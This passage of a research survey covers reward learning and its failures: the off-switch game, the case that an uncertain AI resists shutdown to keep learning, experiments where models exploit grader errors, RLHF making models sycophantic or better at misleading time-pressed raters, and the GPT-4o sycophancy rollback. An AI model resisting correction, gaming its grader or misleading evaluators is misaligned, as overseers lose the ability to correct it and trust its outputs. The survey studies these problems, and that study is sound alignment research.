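Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a limitation that the off switch is the machine's only source of information in their game. If the machine could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute generalized this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. The article *updated deference* argues that a machine which defers because people know something it doesn't would do better still by learning it from them, and would then have no reason to defer.

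*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, illustrates the objection with office supplies. Suppose an AI has two theories left, that people want red paperclips or that they want yellow staples, and considers them equally likely. If it scores 1 for making the right thing and 0 for the wrong one, it can expect 0.5 from either guessing or making half of each. If people would achieve 0.6 on the AI's scale by switching it off and pursuing their own goals, the AI prefers being switched off to either of those options. But it can expect nearly 1 if it can stay on, learn which theory is true and act on it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is still unsure.

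This does little harm if one of the theories is right. But if people want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI will become confident in a false theory and have no reason to let anyone correct it. Making the AI believe it can't learn anything more from people doesn't help, because it would then have less reason to think people know better.

Russell replied in the post that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. If the AI's goal were close enough to the true one to give people 99.9% of what they could have had, he said, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI. He added that a machine would also ask permission to keep observing, unless it was sure that observing was harmless. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long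 before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write to end up far from human values. He said that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that is safe to leave in charge but that people cannot correct.

The post's author thinks the two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing could correct. Russell's 99.9% describes how good the outcome is. This assumes much more than a nearly correct description of what people want, because a description can be accurate for ordinary situations and badly wrong about unusual ones that a powerful optimiser might bring about.

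### When the machine misunderstands the human

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examine how easily the off-switch result breaks in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. Gleave gives the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. The person asks for chocolate, but the AI attributes this to a bias against admitting to such a plain taste. Suppose it believes that vanilla lovers ask for chocolate 60% of the time and chocolate lovers only 40% of the time. Each request for chocolate then multiplies the odds in favour of vanilla by 1.5, so ten requests multiply them by about 58, and the corrections make the AI more confident in its mistake.

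Less bizarre errors can also make the machine act when it should defer. Suppose the machine in the off-switch example is 90% sure that each of its acts is good, when only 60% are, and believes that a rater errs 30% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. It acts without asking and expects to earn 8, but earns 2 on average, while deferring would have earned 5.5. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which errors in the machine's model of possible rewards removed its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues for systems that would obey these commands as long as one small, thoroughly checked component worked as intended, even if the rest did not.

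Freedman and Gleave relax three other assumptions. The first is that the game has one round. If the game has 100 rounds, and the human tells the machine to shut down after its first proposal, the machine may stay on and do nothing until the next round, when it can propose something else. Adding a reply that means "wait" fixes this, because the machine can then infer from an order to shut down that its other ideas are no good either.

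The second assumption is that the human doesn't make mistakes. Over many rounds the human has to judge long plans, which are harder to judge correctly, so the machine has more reason to ignore the human's judgment. The machine could ask about one small step at a time, but that would break the third assumption, that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. In the earlier example, asking the careful rater is worth 3.5 at 60% confidence and only 0.5 at 90%. If each question reduces the payoff by 1, the machine stops asking by the time it is 90% confident.

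Freedman and Gleave note that the machines that broke the rules in their examples usually paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the forbidden act. They suggest that this might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. One commenter doubts that small steps are safer to judge, because a person who approved every bit an AI sent over the internet would have no idea what the message did.

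People can also decide badly because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the machine different information, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the result as showing that even a machine that shares the human's goals may resist being shut down. A model and its rater also have different information when the model has read a whole codebase and the rater has seen only a summary.

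### Telling mistakes from wishes

So far, the machine has had some model of how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't learn that model from behaviour alone.

Suppose a rater keeps comparing short programs that fail on an empty list with longer ones that handle it, and always picks the short one. Each of the following four explanations predicts every vote.

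| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | What a helpful machine should write |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs, and short ones if both work | Never tests an empty list | Programs that handle empty lists |
| Short programs, working or not | Without mistakes | The shortest programs |
| Long programs | Always picks the one they want less | The longest programs |
| Neither | Picks the shorter one out of habit | Either |

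More votes of the same kind can't show what the rater wants. The machine could tell the rater about the bug and see whether the vote changes, but it would then have to explain that reaction too. A rater who switches to the longer program might have wanted working programs all along, or might want to agree with whoever spoke last.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. An explanation fits the person's complete behaviour π when p(R) = π. Some planner fits any R, because p can be a rule that produces π whatever the person wants. This holds even if the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

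Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than π itself. Three absurd ones come close to that minimum:

- The person wants nothing and simply does π.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
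- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that this extra detail makes the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones. Simplicity also doesn't help distinguish the sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the length.

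The result complicates Yudkowsky's point about compact errors. Even when a model has learned the rule behind a rater's votes, the votes don't show whether that rule describes a mistake or a preference.

### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share more than a preference for simple explanations. They must also share assumptions about what others want and how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small set of them into machines. A language model may have learned many of them from text, but its developers would still have to decide which ones it should rely on.

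Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take won't conclude that the student wanted to be late. Shah and colleagues wanted a machine to learn such biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person plans almost perfectly or that the machine is given the person's goals for some of the tasks.

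They simulated people with different biases moving around a grid, and measured how much of the possible reward a machine could earn after inferring what each person wanted. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, the results were:

| What the machine assumed | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person never makes planning mistakes | 67.0% |
| The person makes random mistakes, mostly small ones | 79.7% |
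| The person plans almost perfectly, with biases to learn | 86.4% |
| The person's wants are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Only that the person plans the same way across tasks | 2.6% |

In the last row, the machine had no assumption linking behaviour to wants and learned almost nothing useful, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Learning the biases required a neural network that planned only approximately, and this lowered the machine's results. For a person who made no mistakes, an exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the method that knew some of the person's wants. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. However, the exact planner did much worse with some erratic people, earning less than 10% for two of the twelve kinds.

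Developers can apply the assumption that some wants are known to raters by mixing in programs whose bugs they already know about and seeing which bugs each rater misses. This reveals a rater's blind spots only if the rater treats the planted bugs like any others, and it can't cover bugs the developers would miss too.

*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that a machine that understands people's biases can sometimes learn more from them than from perfectly rational people, because the way someone errs depends on what they want. The paper also finds that a machine that wrongly assumes people are rational can end up with worse beliefs than it started with.

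Another objection is that people may not have definite preferences to infer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which goals a person has from uncertainty about whether those goals are consistent. If some values can't be traded off against each other, no single reward function describes them. The rater who scored the same greeting three different ways may be a simpler case of someone without a definite preference.

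### How far preference training resembles this inference

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that comparisons, corrections and presses of an off switch can all serve as evidence about reward in the same way. Each is a choice from a set of options, and the machine assumes that people more often choose options with higher reward:

P(choosing c) ∝ exp(r(c) / T)

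This is the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two outputs and T = 1, and it describes the erratic human from the off-switch game when the choice is between an act and an off switch. So developers who fit a reward model to raters' comparisons are inferring what raters want, and they assume that raters err at random and mostly when two outputs are close in value. If a rater always passes programs that fail on empty lists, the formula cannot represent this as a mistake, so the reward model learns it as a preference, as in the second explanation in the table of votes.

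In an assistance game, the machine assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, and asks the person when the answer could change its decision. It would also discount a score that it had reason to think was mistaken, whereas standard training rewards the policy for whatever the reward model overrates. The off-switch argument gives no reason to expect a model trained the standard way to accept correction, although it may learn to do so for other reasons.

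Yudkowsky's side also objected that developers have no obvious way to build this kind of uncertainty into a neural network. Russell replied that future systems might combine networks with parts that people can program directly. Some newer work does this on a small scale. Most earlier studies of assistance games considered about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents that can ask a user questions before finishing a task. The agent describes in ordinary words what the user might want, and it needs a model of how the user would reply in each case. In the experiments, another language model plays the user, so the method repeats any errors that model makes about people.

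## What happens when the mistakes follow a pattern

The case for harmless noise assumes that every verdict is equally likely to flip. In the earlier example, flipping a fifth of the choices at random reduced a 90% preference for the better output to 74%, which still kept it ahead. But the flips may cluster. Suppose that on one prompt in ten, where the program might receive an empty list, raters err 70% of the time, and that elsewhere they err 14.4% of the time. The average error rate is still 20%. The recorded preference on the other prompts rises a little, to 78%, but on the empty-list prompts it is

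(1 − 2 × 0.7) × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.34

A reward model that fits these labels scores the worse output 0.66 higher. If a policy initially writes both outputs equally often, training leads it to write the worse one about twice as often as the better one at β = 1, and about 760 times as often at β = 0.1. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.34 more precise but still leaves the worse output ranked higher.

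As with the slanted 1s that annotators called 7s, the order reverses only if the reward model can tell the affected prompts from the rest. If it can't, the best it can do is fit the 74% average. A more capable reward model can therefore learn a worse reward from the same labels.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues tested patterned mistakes by adding them to an otherwise accurate grader. The models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with an accurate grader. In each of 500 training steps, a model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The table shows the share of answers each model got right on 500 new questions after training.

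| Grader used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails right answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
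| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False negatives that followed a pattern mostly delayed learning, as random mistakes did. When the grader failed right answers that used the formula marker, the models first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic as usual. In an extreme version, the grader failed every right answer written in English. At first almost no answer earned a reward, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the arithmetic. With false negatives of this kind, only right answers earn a reward, so a model that avoids the penalized feature gets accurate feedback. If the grader failed every answer in one area of the task, the model would have nothing to learn from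 in that area.

Patterned false positives did lasting harm. When near misses were rewarded, the models quickly learned to produce them, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. The four answers to a question then usually earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stopped. The resulting plateaus may overstate the models' skill, since Qwen got 53.3% right even without training when Egashira and colleagues made its sampling less random.

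### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

A model could have added either word to a correct solution without making it wrong. Instead, the models adopted the whole style of answer in which each word tends to appear. When an answer opened with "Certainly", the model then worked through the sum in the usual way, mostly correctly. Answers containing "python" had a short program followed by an invented result. In one, the model gave −33.0534 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

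Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing a trigger would have received from a perfect grader. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A trigger has a conditional advantage of +0.33 if it appears in both right answers and one wrong answer, and −0.33 if it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones.

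They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the main results.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

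With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was just as poor a sign of correctness, but it was too rare to spread, and the model learned to give right answers without it. Phrases that were more common in right answers spread even when they started out rare, because training was already making right answers more common. Learning then stalled once most wrong answers contained the phrase and passed.

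A grading error does no harm if the model never triggers it. A small Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it learned almost as if the grader were accurate. The consistency of the error also matters. When the grader passed wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models no longer exploited the error.

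### Why the error rate did not predict the outcome

Rad and colleagues' theory for random mistakes predicts that a model learns whenever J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is above zero. The "python" grader passed every right answer, so its J was 1 minus its false-positive rate and could never be negative. Accuracy still fell almost to zero. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but this grader always passed wrong answers in one style and always failed the others. J also fell during training. Few answers contained "python" at first, so the false-positive rate was low, but it rose as the model wrote the word more often.

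Another experiment, by Egashira and colleagues, supports the same point without a trigger word. They halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, allowing only answers above the right one, or only answers below it. The grader now made fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because accepting near misses on both sides still pulls a model towards the right answer, while a one-sided range rewards it for consistently guessing too high or too low.

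Using an accurate grader in every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one in every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Every answer then passed the faulty grader, so only the accurate grader provided useful feedback.

The three outcomes (delay, plateau and collapse) recurred across three repetitions with different random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the planted errors were unusually easy to exploit, because a single word was enough to pass any question.

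### Weak tests that developers already use

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring reward errors. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and a later extension adds about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the tasks, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one set of runs and programs that passed the extra tests in another. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones is a false positive, and it passes the original tests every time the model writes it.

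Overall, the model did not learn to exploit the weak tests more as training went on. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. But they were concentrated in 77 tasks that Zhang had flagged before training. Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and on these tasks some of the programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

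Rewarding programs for passing the original tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 points without much effect on ability. On new tasks, models trained with the extra tests did 0.20 points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Zhang also checked all 2,821 apparent false positives and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. Many of the others failed for reasons other than the model's errors, such as faults in the extra tests.

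The model was mostly writing the same wrong programs before training. On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent false positives (programs that earned the reward but failed the extra tests), the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of untrained models' false positives as of trained models'. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. But there was some pressure in the wrong direction, because only false positives were rewarded in 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed.

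These weak tests probably did less damage than the planted errors because the mistakes were harder to reuse. "Certainly" worked on every sum, so each reward for it strengthened the same habit. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one task usually won't help with another. On the task with the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different. A rater who never tests empty lists is more like the arithmetic grader, because ignoring empty lists is a single habit that gets rewarded across many tasks.

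Zhang's results cover only small models and short training. Two other model families showed the same concentration of false positives, and training them for 800 steps produced no detectable growth. The experiment on one of them, a Llama model, was too small to rule out a moderate rise. On the new tasks whose original tests were weak, the Qwen models trained with the extra tests did 1.6 points better, which hints that training without those tests did some harm. A few tasks accounted for most of that difference, and a second family showed the opposite.

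### When raters reward agreement

People also make mistakes that a model can reuse on many prompts, such as favouring an answer because it agrees with what the user already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on such preferences makes a model agree more often with false beliefs.

They start from the exact solution for a policy trained with a KL penalty, which weights each output by w = exp(r/β). Let g be 1 if an output agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. All averages below are over the outputs of the starting policy. The share of agreeing outputs is the average of g before training and the average of g × w, divided by the average of w, afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives

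change in share = covariance of g and w / average of w

The covariance is positive when agreeing outputs tend to have higher weights than correcting ones, and agreement then becomes more common. If p is the share of agreeing outputs before training, m₁ their average weight and m₀ the average weight of correcting outputs, the same result is

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / average of w

For example, suppose 30% of outputs agree with the user and score 1, while the rest correct the user and score 0. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and the average weight is 1.52, so the share of agreeing outputs rises by 24 points to 54%. If the starting policy almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so moderate training changes little.

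When the penalty is heavy, only average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing outputs score higher on average. When the penalty is light, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting output scores 1, while 90% of agreeing outputs score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Correcting outputs have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.5, so training at β = 10 makes agreement rarer. At β = 1, however, m₁ is 15.7 and m₀ is 2.7, so training makes agreement more common. Developers who check only the reward model's average scores, or train only briefly, could miss the problem.

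Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward back to raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting output, they take P, the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one, and calculate

rater bias = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly and there is enough data, agreeing outputs get a higher average reward exactly when the bias is positive. They can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose raters choose the agreeing output 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreeing outputs then win 54% of comparisons, but the bias is −0.09 because the strong preference against them in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences for them in the other nine.

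To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most prompts, but the endorsing answers scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%.

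They then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The theory predicts this, and it is unsurprising when answers are selected by score. The test was still informative because the prompts had been sorted using scores for a different model's answers. The model also endorsed users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

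These tests begin with trained reward models, so they don't show how much of the bias came from raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

They also derive the smallest change to training that would stop agreement from rising, which is to subtract

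λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing output when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the first example λ is 1, which exactly cancels the one-point advantage. The correction needs a program that can tell when a user's belief is false and an answer endorses it. Such a program would make mistakes of its own, and training could exploit those instead.

### Raters with too little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how training affects what people approve. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. The study compared people's verdicts on the model's output from before and after RLHF, using 250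 questions per task.

Software, not people, supplied the rewards during this training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they first observed the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward imitated this by accepting any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

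| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For the general reward model on the reading task, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless either.

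On the programming task, the trained model made fewer of the errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. It also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

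For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for true correctness. These models became more accurate, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. People also accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that errors in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the damage.

The reading results have a serious weakness. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of examples. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models, which weren't given the stories, had little basis for judging its answers.

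Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model after switching to a newer Llama model, restoring the full stories and making some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer Llama model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why accuracy failed to improve, but it may not explain why accuracy fell in the original study. They did not repeat the study with human judges.

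In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defended the design by arguing that many developers cut long inputs to save computation, and that people with little time can't check long articles. This makes the experiment a reasonable model of a grader who can't see the evidence, but much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally supply the text a question is about.

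The programming results are more reliable. The code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions but left the rest complete. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The training reward tended to miss the same errors that the students missed. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two students' verdicts (0.63). A model that learned to pass the easiest tests therefore also learned to write programs that the students would accept.

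*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF made a model's answers more satisfying but less honest. After training, more than 80% of the answers got the highest rating, a 48% increase. In simulated shopping advice, the model also made more unverified claims and used more vague wording, empty rhetoric and misleading selections of true facts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

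OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful separately, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

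Like the new reward, the checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But they liked the same things as the people whose feedback had shaped the reward, so their approval couldn't reveal the problem. The automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

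Later reporting disagrees with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users in the trial came back more often. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, dates one of the first warning signs to March, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency.

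OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effect of the buttons from the other changes. It is also unclear how many of the approving clicks were mistakes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because its replacement seemed cold. Some evidently wanted a warm, agreeable model, even if they wouldn't have wanted it to endorse a bad decision.

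Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. OpenAI traced the habit to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training reward had accidentally favoured metaphors about them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. An error in the reward for one style of answer can therefore affect other styles and later models.

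### Exploiting a mistake without representing a rater

None of these results requires a model to know anything about who is judging it. In the arithmetic experiments, the grader was a program, and the prompts gave no hint of which words it rewarded. Some answers happened to contain "python" and passed, so the updates made similar answers more common. Flattery can become more common in the same way if it usually earns a thumbs-up, even if the model doesn't predict how any user will react.

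In the programming task, wrong programs passed tests that the students wrote only after training had ended. This result looks the most like prediction, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict such tests. But the students' tests and the tests in the training reward were both simple, so learning to get simple cases right would have been enough to pass them.

The evidence therefore supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Models can learn a grader's regular mistakes, and more training doesn't reliably remove them. But whether a model exploits a mistake seems to depend on whether it already sometimes produces the rewarded feature, and on whether the grader rewards that feature across many prompts. Turner's account of rewards as reinforcement predicts much the same. These experiments don't show whether models also come to understand their graders, as Wentworth and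 Cotra expect.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing the grader's mistake after training and telling the model about the change. A model that had learned only a habit would keep writing "python" until new rewards trained the habit out, while a model that was predicting its grader could switch immediately.

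## What a model learns when raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they examined came from vague prompts or differences in taste. A better grader would correct a mistake such as passing a wrong sum, but no grader can correct a difference in taste.

Taste doesn't explain every dispute, however. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at answers that several people had rated from 0 to 4. The ratings were at least two points apart on 43% of the answers for helpfulness and 42% for correctness. Correctness is seldom a matter of taste, so some of those raters probably missed an error or read the scale differently. A reward model that gives each output a single score treats both kinds of dispute alike, by adding up the votes.

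### How pooled votes become a ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see. It could be who the rater is, how much they earn or which instructions they received. They prove that when developers pool such votes, the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule:

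Borda count of an output = its average chance of beating each of the alternatives

The proof assumes many votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every output any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version. Training settles when each output's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. Raising an output's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so of two outputs, the one that wins more often must end up with the higher score.

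Suppose 60% of raters prefer output a to b and b to c, while the other 40% prefer b to c and c to a.

| Output | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most raters prefer output a to output b, but the best-fitting scores put b 0.30 above a. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts by writing the two equally often ends up writing b 21 times as often as a. If developers remove c from the comparisons, a scores 0.41 above b, and the same training makes the policy write a 58 times as often as b. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases. Including c puts b ahead because every rater prefers b to c, even though c is nobody's favourite.

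The result also depends on how often c appears. If developers draw both outputs in each comparison from a common pool, a wins when c makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and b wins when it makes up more. This matters because the outputs usually come from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many near-duplicates, but developers must first decide how similar two outputs must be to count as near-duplicates.

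One argument for b is that every rater puts it first or second, while 40% put a last. Borda counts favour such compromises, though critics complain that they also favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Many developers get a different result, perhaps without intending to, because they replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, so a ranks first because it wins both of its contests. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that standard training also respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. The "majority" on each pair is then just the rater who happened to label it.

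### Strong feelings and tactical votes

A vote records which output a rater prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American aid for students from poorer families. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the answer's value by 1 unit for each of the 80% who don't need it, and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning it then adds 3.2 units per user on average, but loses 80% of the comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

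Pooled votes rank outputs by average value if the hidden differences spread people's opinions in the same way for every output. That condition doesn't hold in general, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. One advantage of ignoring how strongly people feel is that a small group with extreme views can't outweigh everyone else.

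Borda counts also reward tactical voting. In the example with three outputs, the raters who want a could claim to prefer c to b. If more than a third of them did, b's score would fall below 0.6 and a would win. Their false votes would follow a pattern, so disagreement can produce systematic errors in the labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed learning method, the Median-of-MLEs, that leaves raters with little to gain from lying.

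### When opposite rewards cancel

If half of the raters prefer heavily commented code and half prefer sparse comments, the reward model that best fits their ratings scores the two styles equally. Training with a KL penalty then leaves the odds between the styles unchanged. A model that wrote heavy comments 90% of the time before this training still does so afterwards, because it learned that habit from earlier text and example answers. Rewards for things both groups want, such as programs that run, still have their usual effect.

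A modest majority of raters may not be enough to change a model's habit of writing heavy comments. If 60% of raters prefer sparse comments, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of sparse comments by 1.5, and the model still writes heavy ones 86% of the time. With the same votes, training at β = 0.1 reduces heavy comments to 13.5%. The strength of the penalty therefore determines whether the model mostly follows the majority or its earlier training.

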